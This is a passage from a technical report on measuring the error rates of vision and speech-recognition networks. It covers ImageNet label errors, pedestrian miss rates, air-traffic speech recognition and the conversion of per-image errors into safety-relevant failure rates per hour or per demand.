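### The origin of the 97% figure

The National Academies attribute an accuracy of 97.0% to "today's best-performing computer vision algorithm" and cite Tan and Le's paper. In that paper, 97.0% is the top-5 score of EfficientNet-B7, whose top-1 score is 84.3%. (The abstract of *EfficientNet* in the conference proceedings gives 97.1% and 84.4%.) The 97.0% figure was six years old when the committee published it, and another network in the same paper had equalled it.

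Elsewhere, the National Academies state that deep learning has reduced the ImageNet error rate from 26% to less than 3%, again without saying whether they mean top-1 or top-5 error. These must be top-5 figures too. AlexNet, which outperformed the older methods in 2012, has a top-1 error rate of about 43%, so the older methods cannot have had a top-1 error rate as low as 26%.

Allowing five guesses makes some sense for pictures with several objects in them, but a car has to act on its top guess. If "pedestrian" were the fifth guess, after four kinds of street furniture, the car might well drive on. The same network's top-1 error rate is 15.7%, about five times the 3% that the committee's figure implies, so the committee's comparison makes the network look more reliable than it is. The committee's conclusion still stands, because the gap is already seven or more orders of magnitude and using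 the top-1 rate widens it by less than one.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

A test counts every answer that differs from the label as the network's error, even when the label is wrong. ImageNet's labels typically come from the search query that found the picture. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images, with suggestions from several AI models, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, a very similar snake, which the annotators identified after a reverse image search led them to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

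A third of the pictures show objects from more than one class, so under the original labels a network could be marked wrong for naming a desk when the label was the computer mouse on it. Another 3.8% show no object from any of the thousand classes. An earlier audit, which Rozumnyi and colleagues cite, estimated that only about 6% of the labels were wrong.

Excluding the pictures that fit no class leaves 48,114, and the relabelling showed that 4,150 of these had a wrong original label. A perfect classifier would disagree with all 4,150, so it could score at most 91.4% against the original labels, compared with 91.3% for EVA-02.

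However, EVA-02 also scores only 91.4% against the corrected labels, so it is not nearly perfect. The published accuracies imply that it gave the right answer on about 1,400 of the pictures with wrong labels. These answers were counted as errors under the original labels and made up a third of its apparent errors. Its total score hardly changed after the correction, so it must have lost about as many points as it gained, on pictures where it had given the same wrong answer as the original label. The most likely explanation is that the training images contain similar labelling mistakes and the network learned them.

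EVA-02's error rate is about 3% on pictures where the old and new labels agree and about 66% where they disagree. Many of the pictures with conflicting labels are also hard for people, which is presumably how they came to be mislabelled. A developer who dropped the pictures with conflicting labels as unreliable would get a much better score, partly because the test would be easier.

The corrected labels are not final either. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 2,597 images that the annotators had not assigned to any class. Of these, 962 showed an object from one of the thousand classes and 655 clearly did not. The reviewers could not decide about the other 980, which make up 2% of the validation set.

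Wrong labels limit how low an error rate a test can demonstrate. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect network will appear to err on 1% of the pictures, and a network with a lower measured error rate must be repeating some of the labeling mistakes. To demonstrate an error rate of one in a million, a tester would need labels that are wrong less than once in a million. ImageNet's labels are still far less accurate than this after several audits.

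Pedestrian data have the same problem, along with disagreements about what to count. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that the Caltech pedestrian set labels a person walking in an enclosed corridor above the street as a pedestrian. A detector that ignored this person would be marked wrong, although no car could hit them.

### Errors that matter for safety

ImageNet accuracy counts every misclassification equally. Mistaking one breed of terrier for another lowers the score as much as mistaking an ambulance for a shop front, and the thousand classes do not include pedestrians. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to safety, even when the labels are right.

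Suppose that two networks each describe 10,000 pictures of roads, of which 500 show a pedestrian. The numbers are invented.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless confusions, such as a van for a lorry | 900 | 50 |
| Pedestrians missed | 1 | 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| Miss rate for pedestrians | 0.2% | 10% |

Network B has the higher overall accuracy, but it misses fifty times as many pedestrians as network A. For automatic braking, the miss rate is therefore the more relevant measure. However, only 500 of the 10,000 pictures tested whether the networks could find a pedestrian, and network A's miss rate of 0.2% is based on a single miss.

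A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every picture would never miss one, but it would also prevent the car from moving. False alarms need their own limit too, because a car that brakes hard for no reason on a motorway may be hit from behind.

Miss rates also vary between groups of pedestrians. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested several detectors trained on CityPersons and found that they missed about 22% of pedestrians on average. They missed people seen from the side more often than people facing towards or away from the camera, and people with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride. Someone seen from the side is often crossing the road, and someone with their legs together may be waiting to cross. The average miss rate can therefore be lower than the rate for the people a car is most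 likely to hit.

The miss rate can also look worse, because many of the people a detector misses are far away or behind a fence. An engineer should define the group exposed to the hazard, such as people in the car's path and within its braking distance, and measure the miss rate for that group.

For some tasks, a miss is harder to define. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, describe a network that locates the corners of a runway, from which a second program calculates the aircraft's position. The network's answers are always off by some distance, often less than one pixel. The researchers warn that the position calculation becomes sensitive to small errors at low altitude. An error that is harmless several kilometres out could therefore be serious just before touchdown. A single miss rate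 for the whole approach would hide this difference, so the engineer needs a separate error limit for each stage.

### Rebuilding the test set

Tan and Le's extra 100,000 images came from the original ImageNet collection. ImageNetV2 provides a harder check, with 10,000 new pictures collected by closely following the original procedure.

Volkov and colleagues looked for wrong labels by taking two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and keeping only the pictures on which both gave the same answer. The shared answer was wrong 4.7% of the time on ImageNet with the corrected labels, and disagreed with the label 11.2% of the time on ImageNetV2 with its original labels. They attribute the whole increase to wrong labels and conclude that ImageNetV2 has at least 436 of them.

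That conclusion assumes the two models are as accurate on the new pictures as on the old ones. If the new pictures are harder, some of the 436 are the models' own mistakes. Either way, the apparent error rate more than doubled on pictures that were supposed to be equivalent. The close agreement Tan and Le found shows how well a held-out test predicts performance on pictures from the same collection, but not on pictures from a new one.

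### Images that differ from the training data

Lohn's experiment went further by testing five networks on degraded pictures, which they had not been trained to handle. Tan and Le report top-1 accuracy on clean images for three of the five: 76.0% for ResNet-50, 78.8% for Inception-v3 and 79.0% for Xception. The other two were VGG-16 and VGG-19.

At the strongest settings, each pixel had a 30% chance of turning black or white, darkening lowered the brightness by 220 on a scale that normally runs to 255, and a square 150 pixels wide covered part of the picture.

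Lohn published the accuracies as curves, not a table. As Gaussian blur increased, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering about the same area, which matters for a camera in falling snow. No network was the most robust overall. The two VGG networks were comparatively robust to changes in brightness, while Inception and Xception were more robust to noise.

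He concluded that performance declines in a way "not so starkly different from humans". The evidence is weak because he did not test people on these pictures, and he cites an earlier study in which people outperformed networks on most kinds of damage. A gradual decline is also not very reassuring when the error rate starts above 20%, but it does let testers measure how quickly a network gets worse instead of treating every unfamiliar picture as a total failure.

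*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) reports tests of newer networks trained to identify aircraft in photographs. Adding noise to the photographs raised one network's error rate from 8.0% to 18.2% and another's from 10.8% to 32.4%. The error rate of the most robust network listed rose from 3.4% to 5.4%. All three had the same basic design but differed in their earlier training, so a developer cannot assume that a network will tolerate noise because a similar one does.

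Accuracy can fall even when pictures are undamaged. Volkov and colleagues cut out each labelled object, removing most of its surroundings, and tested the networks on the cut-outs. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% on whole pictures to 58% on the cut-outs, many of which were small. It had evidently relied on the background, or on the object being large and central, more than its accuracy on whole pictures suggested.

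Lohn proposes that certifiers sort conditions into levels according to how far they are from the training data, estimate how often each level will occur, and set an acceptable error rate for each. The same information gives an overall miss rate for a particular use. In an invented example, a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear daylight, 10% in rain or at dusk, and 50% in heavy snow. If these conditions account for 90%, 9% and 1% of its encounters with pedestrians, its overall miss rate is

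(0.90 × 0.02) + (0.09 × 0.10) + (0.01 × 0.50) = 0.032

or 3.2%. The snow accounts for about a sixth of the misses, although it makes up only a hundredth of the encounters. The maker could exclude it from the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. The miss rate in the remaining conditions would then be about 2.7%, provided that the car reliably stayed out of the snow.

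## Measuring the error rate of speech recognition

The usual error rate for speech recognition is based on individual words rather than whole recordings. An image classifier gives each photograph a single answer that is either right or wrong, but a speech recogniser produces a string of words and can replace a word, leave one out or add one that nobody said.

### Word error rate

Testers compare the recogniser's transcript with a person's transcript of the same recording. If the recogniser substitutes S words, deletes D and inserts I, and the speaker actually said N words, the word error rate is

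(S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose a controller says "speedbird four one two descend flight level two four zero", which sends a British Airways flight down to about 24,000 feet. The recogniser outputs "speedbird four one two descending level two five zero please". It has substituted two words ("descending" and "five"), deleted one ("flight") and inserted one ("please"). The word error rate is these four errors divided by the ten words spoken, or 40%. Only the "five" matters, because it changes the altitude from about 24,000 feet to about 25,000.

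Testers usually standardise both transcripts before counting errors. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of recognisers, which removes punctuation, capitalisation and fillers such as "uh" from the transcripts and converts number words to digits. Otherwise, writing "0" for "zero" would count as an error.

### Current scores

Recorded audiobooks are the easiest common test. On the clean part of LibriSpeech, a collection of such recordings, the recogniser in the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gets about 1.2% of words wrong. This is the developers' own figure, but they also tested competing systems the same way, and GPT-4o Transcribe got 1.58% wrong. Deep Speech 2, the recogniser in Lohn's comparison, got 3.1% wrong at best.

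The public ranking averages results from eight English test sets, which include meetings, company earnings calls and speeches in the European Parliament. Cohere Labs Transcribe led in March 2026 with an average word error rate of 5.42%, while Whisper large-v3, a widely used model from OpenAI, had 7.44%. Two developers have since claimed lower averages, 5.04% for Audio8's *ARK-ASR-3B* and 4.87% for OpenMOSS's *MOSS-Transcribe-preview-2B*, but both averages leave out one of the eight sets. Results also vary widely between test sets. The OpenMOSS model has an error rate of 1.21% on clean audiobooks and 8.37% on meetings. Srivastav and colleagues say they cannot rule out that some models trained on the test recordings.

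Air-traffic radio is much harder to transcribe, because people speak fast over a poor channel and use callsigns and place names that rarely occur elsewhere. *ATCCaps* (2026) tests a version of Whisper further trained on air-traffic speech, which got at least one word in seven wrong. The test was meant to check that a new dataset was usable, so a better recogniser might make fewer errors. Many of the remaining errors were in long callsigns and place names, which are among the words that matter most.

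| Speech | Recogniser | Test set | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR | LibriSpeech clean | 1.19% |
| Audiobooks, noisier | Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR | LibriSpeech other | 2.24% |
| Mixed English | Cohere Labs Transcribe | Eight public sets | 5.42% |
| Air traffic | Whisper, adapted | ATCCaps | 14.85% |
| Air traffic | Whisper, adapted | UWB-ATCC | 20.02% |

Error rates are much lower on simulated traffic than on real radio. *ASTRA* (2026) quotes an error rate for WhisperATC, another adapted version of Whisper, of 1.19% on simulated recordings and 16.74% on the ATCO2 collection of real traffic. The second figure needs some caution because *ASTRA* gives the same figure for a different model on a different test, but a large difference between simulated and real recordings fits the other results.

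### From wrong words to wrong instructions

If each word has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that a ten-word instruction contains at least one error is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40%. At the audiobook rate of 1.19% it would be 11%, and at 14.85% it would be 80%. In practice errors bunch together in the noisy transmissions, which lowers these figures somewhat. If half of all transmissions were perfectly clear and the other half had a 10% word error rate, the average would still be 5%, but only about 33% of ten-word instructions would contain an error.

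Many of those errors are harmless. *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (2023), which describes a simulator trial for Frankfurt Airport, gives an example with 21 spoken words. The recogniser outputs "to" for "two", "frans" for "france" and "holding" for "hold", which is a word error rate of 14%. The software that interprets the transcript still extracts every instruction correctly, including which aircraft to wait for and where to stop.

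A single wrong digit can do more damage than three errors in less important words. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) grades the messages in which pilots repeat their instructions by the consequences of any discrepancy. An added "ehm" counts as harmless, but leaving out the assigned heading counts as an error, because the controller can no longer check which way the aircraft will turn.

Air-traffic researchers also count whole commands. *How to Measure Speech Recognition Performance in the Air Traffic Control Domain* uses three rates: the share of commands the system recognises correctly, the share it gets wrong, and the share it rejects by giving no answer. Getting a command wrong is usually worse than rejecting it, because a controller who sees a blank field knows to fill it in but may not notice a plausible wrong value.

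*Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* (Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which 12 Austrian controllers handled simulated arrivals at Vienna. The recogniser filled in the radar labels, the blocks of text beside each aircraft on the controller's screen. Its word error rate was 3.1%. A command counted as correct only if the callsign, type of command, value, unit and any conditions were all right. The system recognised 92.1% of commands correctly, got 2.8% wrong and rejected the other 5%. It got 0.6% of callsigns wrong, or one in 165.

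If word errors were independent, a word error rate of 3.1% would cause at least one mistake in 27% of ten-word commands. The actual share of wrong or rejected commands was under 8%, partly because many word errors are harmless and partly because the system uses data on which aircraft are nearby and what a controller might plausibly tell them. In the Frankfurt trial, such data raised the share of correctly recognised commands by more than 15 percentage points.

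Results on live radio can be far worse. *Improving callsign recognition with air-surveillance data in air-traffic communication* (2021) starts from a recogniser that had a word error rate of 28.0% on live radio recordings and got only 41.3% of callsigns completely right. Newer recognisers do better, but a safety case that relied on the Vienna figures would need evidence from the radio channel that the controllers use.

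Developers can also reduce wrong answers by making the system reject more inputs, a trade-off similar to choosing the threshold of a pedestrian detector. In a Spanish trial that Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues describe, the system highlighted an aircraft only if it had recognised the complete callsign and found it in the flight plans. It never highlighted the wrong aircraft, but it missed many callsigns, and the controllers said they would accept an occasional wrong highlight in return for more correct ones.

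### Text that nobody said

Some recognisers produce fluent text that has no basis in the recording, which researchers call hallucination. A low word error rate is little evidence that a recogniser avoids this, because most test recordings contain speech throughout. The rate is undefined for a recording without speech, because it is calculated by dividing by the number of words spoken. Researchers instead play the recogniser clips of noise or music and count how often it produces any text.

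*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained material that was not in the recording. About 38% of those, or roughly one in 260 of all transcripts, included something potentially harmful or misleading. Long pauses made invented material more common.

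The rates are much higher when the audio contains no speech. Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of the clips in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). In *Calm-Whisper* (2025), it did so for 99.97% of a collection of city sounds, compared with 13.52% for Conformer-CTC-Large, a recogniser of a different design. Whisper wrote only the word "so" for over half of the clips, which is easy to ignore, but 8.5% of the invented transcripts were longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words). The gap between the two Whisper rates suggests that they depend heavily on the choice of clips and settings, so neither is a general property of the model.

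Later models still have the problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, reports rates of 25.2% for both Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, 29.3% for Fun-ASR and 4.5% for the researchers' own model. The researchers compiled the noise clips themselves, so the figures don't show how much these models improve on Whisper, but they do show that training can reduce the rate considerably. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, so its faults may persist in those models.

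In air traffic control, people press a button to transmit. A recogniser that runs only while the button is down processes less silence than one that runs all day, but it can still display "a command never given", which Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues list among the failures they assess.

### How often people mishear each other

Radio procedure already allows for human mistakes. The pilot repeats each instruction (the readback), and the controller listens and corrects any errors. A misunderstanding goes uncorrected only if the pilot reads back the wrong thing and the controller fails to notice, a second mistake called a hearback error.

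Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, review the measured rates. Studies of American control towers in the 1990s found errors in at most 1% of readbacks, and controllers failed to correct 40% of them. Together these leave at most

0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004

or four uncorrected errors per 1,000 instructions. A later study of approach control found readback errors of 6%, of which controllers missed 92%, which leaves 55 per 1,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that different methods may explain the difference. The definition of an error certainly has a large effect. The Flight Safety Foundation (1997) summarises an analysis in which 40% of controllers' "communication elements" contained at least one error, but that analysis counted the omission of key words, which controllers often leave out.

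Very few of these errors lead to an incident. Chen and colleagues estimate one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without permission) for every 163,000 uncorrected readback errors, or every 40.7 million commands. They assume one readback error an hour on each of two frequencies at about 500 towers, and their totals require that rate to hold day and night for six years. Small towers are probably quieter than that, so there were probably fewer errors than they assume, and each was more likely to cause an incursion. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, it shows that a failure rate can be far lower than an error rate when later checks catch most mistakes.

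A recogniser could add another check by comparing the controller's instruction with the pilot's repetition of it, known as the readback. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) reports that such a system detected 81% of readback errors in recordings from Isavia, which runs Iceland's air traffic control. False alarms limit its usefulness. If 1,000 readbacks contained ten errors, the system would catch about eight. If it also raised a false alarm on 1% of the 990 correct readbacks, controllers would get about ten more alerts, and more than half of all alerts would be false.

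### Where air traffic control uses speech recognition

Training is the established use of speech recognition in air traffic control. The FAA and the German air traffic service, among others, have used recognisers in simulators to replace the people who play the pilots, so a wrong word spoils an exercise but endangers nobody. The FAA has also demonstrated a prototype at John F. Kennedy International Airport that processes tower controllers' speech to help monitor safety on the ground. The German Aerospace Center's *How speech recognition software can improve air traffic control* describes a planned use at Frankfurt, where controllers were to start entering every spoken taxi clearance by hand in 2024. A recogniser would make these entries instead, and the controllers would correct them.

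Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the industry had not yet deployed speech recognition in the systems that controllers use with real traffic. Their trials used it only to highlight callsigns, list commands and fill in radar labels. None of the trials put a recogniser in a cockpit or let one give instructions to an aircraft.

They identified eight hazards, such as highlighting the wrong aircraft or showing a wrong command. The European scheme they followed has five severity classes, with limits from 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for accidents to 10⁻³ for significant incidents, and no limit for events without an immediate effect on safety. A workshop of three controllers, designers and safety experts judged that none of the hazards was significant for safety, so the recogniser had no numerical safety target. The requirement that fewer than 2.5% of controllers' commands be wrong was based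 on what controllers need to work with the system. The error rate was 2.4% for the commands that appear in radar labels, which met the requirement, but 2.8% for all commands, which did not.

The judgement depends on the controller and other monitoring tools catching the recogniser's mistakes. In the trial, controllers corrected only about half of the label entries that the recogniser had missed or got wrong, which gives some reason to doubt that this will happen reliably. Values that they neither rejected nor corrected took effect after ten seconds, and 3.4% of the commands ended up wrong or missing in the labels. The Frankfurt researchers considered a stricter arrangement in which a safety-critical entry takes effect only after the controller approves it.

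Typing was less accurate, however. Without the recogniser, the controllers left 617 of 6,320 commands (9.8%) wrong or missing, although Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues give the figure as 11.6%. For this task the recogniser seems to have made the labels more accurate, even though it was wrong far more often than any of the usual safety targets would allow.

### A command error rate and the per-demand grades

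Suppose that a future warning program relies on the radar labels. It alerts the controller when an aircraft flies to a different height from the one in its label, so it has a job to do only when a pilot departs from an instruction. If the label is wrong at that moment, the program may stay silent. Assume that it always does, that everything else works perfectly and that nobody corrects the labels. The probability of failure on demand then equals the command error rate:

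2.4% = 2.4 × 10⁻² per demand

This error rate falls within SIL 1, the weakest grade in IEC 61508, which runs from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹. It would have to fall by a factor of 2.4 to reach SIL 2 and 240 to reach SIL 4. The 3.4% of commands that were wrong or missing after the controllers' corrections is also within SIL 1. Labels typed by hand would only just qualify for SIL 1 at an error rate of 9.8%, and would not qualify at 11.6%.

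In a busy sector, pilots would depart from their instructions more than once a year, so the standard would require a rate per hour instead. The choice matters even more if each wrong label counts as a failure in itself. Controllers in the Vienna trial gave about 460 label commands an hour with the recogniser (6,400 in 14 hours). At an error rate of 2.4%, the recogniser would get about 11 of them wrong every hour, while the weakest per-hour grade allows one failure in 100,000 hours.

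## Converting errors per input into failures per hour or per demand

In the Vienna trial, the recogniser got about 11 radar-label commands wrong every hour. A program that warned of pilots straying from their instructions would fail less often, because a wrong label would matter only if that pilot strayed. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, point out that whether a network's error becomes a failure depends on the system around it and on how critical the situation is. Converting an error rate into a failure rate requires quantifying both.

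### The formula

For a situation that arises from time to time, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road,

harmful events per hour = situations per hour × P(function fails in the situation) × P(failure causes harm)

The middle term depends on the network's error rate, how many inputs the network receives during the situation, and how many it must get wrong before the function fails. If the target is a probability of failure on demand, the middle term is enough, because each situation is a demand.

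*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. One of its examples, with illustrative numbers, concerns a vehicle that has stopped partly across the lane. The car in front steers round it, and the automated car has to notice it and brake. This happens once every 50 hours. A car that does not react always hits the obstacle, and one such collision in ten is fatal. A system that never reacted would therefore cause

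0.02 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002

fatal collisions per hour. If the designers allow 10⁻⁹ per hour for this situation, the system may fail in at most

10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of encounters, or one in two million. In the same illustrative figures, human drivers cause ten deaths in a billion hours, so this one situation may use up a tenth of the risk that would make the system as dangerous as they are.

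Some situations are so rare that the system need not handle them. In the framework, the estimated rate at which a tree falls into the gap between the automated car and the one ahead is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even if the detector missed every falling tree, the car never reacted, and one such collision in ten caused severe injury, the result would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, which the designers accept.

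For situations that last, such as following a lorry for half an hour, the framework replaces the first two terms with the share of driving time spent in the situation and the number of failures per hour during it.

Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer if the same thing affects two of the terms. The framework gives the example of lorries, which are sometimes hard to track because of their length and may also cause different injuries in a collision. Suppose that a tenth of encounters involve lorries and the rest involve cars, and that the system fails in one in 100,000 encounters with lorries and one in a million with cars. Suppose also that half of collisions with lorries and a tenth of collisions with cars cause severe injury. Multiplying the average failure probability by the average injury probability gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter. Calculating the two groups separately and adding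 them gives 5.9 × 10⁻⁷, more than twice as much.

The formula also treats every encounter as either a success or a failure. A car that detects an obstacle late may still slow enough to make the collision less serious, so a pass/fail criterion would overstate the risk. BMW's framework therefore uses the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle.

### Pai's aircraft braking example

Pai's network detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the pilots. Losing the warning is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Assuming an average flight of four hours with two signs, Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The halving is valid if the aircraft passes one sign on its way to the runway and another on its way back.

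The number of images depends on how quickly the aircraft can stop. The network has to detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the three seconds that Pai allows for the pilot to react, and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves about 19 metres for detecting the sign. The aircraft covers this distance in 1.2 seconds, during which the network processes twelve images.

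A simple rule then combines the twelve answers. If the network finds the sign in at least six images, in any order, the system confirms it. The function therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in each image, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k images the network misses, such as 792 ways for seven images. The other two factors are the chance that it misses those k images and the chance that it finds the sign in the rest. (Two of Pai's equations misprint the last exponent as n − 1, where n is the number of images, but his results agree with the correct version.)

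The result equals the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, so a network that misses the sign in 12% of images meets the budget. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. If a single missed image counted as a failure, as in Lohn's frame-rate calculation, the network could miss only about one image in 60,000.

The same formula gives the following results for other miss rates:

| Miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign, if misses are independent |
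|---|---|
| 12.4% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

If the system had twelve images in BMW's blocked-lane case and applied the same rule, a 5% miss rate per image would meet the limit. At 2%, the system would miss fewer than one sign in a billion. These error rates are ordinary for a neural network, so if the formula were right, ordinary networks would already meet the safety targets.

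The choice of formula also matters. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) analysed the same system with the Poisson distribution, which is less exact than the binomial formula, and allowed a miss rate of 19% with five detections needed for confirmation. Under the binomial formula, that combination misses about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the budget.

Pai also calculates how many images a test would need to tell the required 10% from the tolerable 12.4%. He allows the measured rate to differ from the true one by half the gap between them, ε = 0.012, and accepts a chance of δ = 0.001 that it differs by more. A general result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of test images:

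n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²), or at least 26,393

Pai describes this number as pessimistic because the inequality does not account for how the errors are distributed. The usual normal approximation would require only about 6,800 images. Both figures assume that the images are independent, which twelve frames of the same sign are not, so the test would need something closer to 26,393 separate approaches.

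### When misses are not independent

Twelve images taken within about a second show the same sign, in the same light, from nearly the same place. If dirt on the sign makes the network miss it in one image, the network will probably miss it in the next. Pai concedes that the images are not independent. He argues that it is reasonable to assume misses are random when setting the requirements, which meet the budget by construction, and that developers must check the finished system on realistic sequences.

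Pai's 10% per-image limit is a useful design target, but a network can meet it and still be unsafe. If a network missed one sign in ten in every image of that sign, and never missed the others, it would satisfy the limit but miss 500 times as many signs as the budget allows. Developers using Pai's method would catch this only because he also sets a requirement for whole taxi operations, which they have to verify separately.

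The same measured miss rate of 2% can produce very different results:

| How the misses occur | Miss rate per image | Probability of missing a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 2% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One sign in 1,000 in every image, the others independently at 1.9% | 2% | 10⁻³ |
| One sign in 50 in every image, the others never | 2% | 2 × 10⁻² |

A test that counted only wrong images would give all three networks the same score. The second network fails about a million times as often as the first and exceeds even the budget for a minor failure condition. If s is the share of encounters in which the network misses the object every time, the probability of failure is

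P(failure) = s + (1 − s) × P(failure in the remaining encounters)

The miss rate per encounter can never be lower than s, the share of signs that are persistently invisible. Taking a hundred images instead of twelve would reduce the second term but leave s unchanged. To meet a target of one miss in a billion encounters, fewer than one sign in a billion can be persistently invisible, and the miss rate per image provides almost no information about whether that is true.

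### How long real misses last

In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) ran PointPillars, a detector that works on laser scans, on 1.4 hours of recorded driving (25,200 frames). They counted only misses that could lead to a collision with severe or fatal injuries, and found three, lasting 17 frames in total.

If the 17 missed frames had been scattered at random, the chance that a given one was immediately followed by another would have been less than one in 1,000. If each of the three misses was an unbroken run, 14 of the 17 frames were immediately followed by another missed frame. At five frames a second, the average miss lasted just over a second, nearly all the time Pai's system has to find a sign. Three misses are too few to estimate their typical length reliably, but they are hard to reconcile with frames failing independently.

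The danger from misses also comes mainly from long gaps between detections. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested how an automated car coped with modelled perception errors while following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect.

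### From missed frames to a crash with a stopped car

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) carries out the whole conversion for an automated car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The car's tracker, a program that keeps a record of objects detected in earlier frames, drops the stopped vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, another five frames without braking make a crash unavoidable, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames out of no more than 55 during the approach. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses these figures and counts a miss as hazardous only if it occurs within a set region of the image.

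The detector, again PointPillars, missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues replaced these rates with cautious upper bounds of 6.7% and 11.0%. The binomial formula then gave crash probabilities of about 10⁻⁵ for an ordinary approach and 2 × 10⁻³ for a crowded one. Weighting these by how common each kind of scene is gave about 10⁻⁴ per approach.

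Crowded scenes are rare and the detector did slightly better in them, but they account for nearly nine-tenths of that figure because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. Using the measured rates instead of the upper bounds gives about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, some 170 times lower. Because a crash takes 14 misses, an uncertainty of a few percentage points per frame grows to two orders of magnitude per approach.

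Salay and colleagues' final bound is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for each tenth of a second, so it is not directly comparable with the hourly rates in the automotive standard, although the figure looks similar. They assume a stopped vehicle at every junction and a junction every 500 metres, so a car at 40 km/h makes 80 approaches an hour. Under these assumptions, the bound converts to 0.008 crashes per hour, or about one every 125 hours.

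This is meant as an upper bound, because few cars encounter a stopped vehicle at every junction, and 14 misses spread over the approach may do no harm if the tracker bridges the short gaps. But the calculation also assumes independent misses, which makes the result too low. Salay and colleagues accept the assumption for typical cars, but expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to keep missing it. They also suggest that errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame, whereas errors caused by how a car's surface reflects the laser will persist. If the detector missed one stopped car in 1,000 throughout the approach, the crash probability would be at least 10⁻³ per approach, ten times their bound.

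### Collisions on German motorways

Oboril and colleagues made their measurement as part of a model that links perception errors to collisions. They define a failure as a collision with severe or fatal injuries. They estimate that human drivers on German motorways cause one such collision in about 130,000 hours, and they consider one in a million hours a good target for automated cars.

The model multiplies the rate of severe misses by the share of time in which a miss would cause a collision. Oboril and colleagues took that share from 150 hours of motorway traffic filmed by drones. They counted a situation as dangerous if the car ahead was braking, or if the car behind could reach it within five seconds. Across all speeds from 80 to 180 km/h, cars spent 19.9% of their time in such situations. One collision in a million hours therefore allows

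10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

severe misses per hour. Oboril and colleagues summarise this as an error rate below 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000, and do not always state the unit. As a rate per image, 10⁻⁵ might seem within reach of a very good network. At ten images a second, however, it would mean 0.36 errors an hour, which is 72,000 times too many if each one is a severe miss.

About one severe miss in five leads to a collision in this model, whereas Chen and colleagues estimated one runway incursion for every 163,000 uncorrected readback errors. The difference arises largely because Oboril and colleagues count only misses that change the car's decision about whether it is safe and could lead to a serious collision. They would not count overlooking a car two lanes away.

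Several other assumptions affect the result:

- The car stays in its lane, and the only perception errors are misses.
- The miss rate is the same at every speed.
- An automated car meets dangerous situations as often as a human driver does.
- Misses and dangerous situations are independent of each other.

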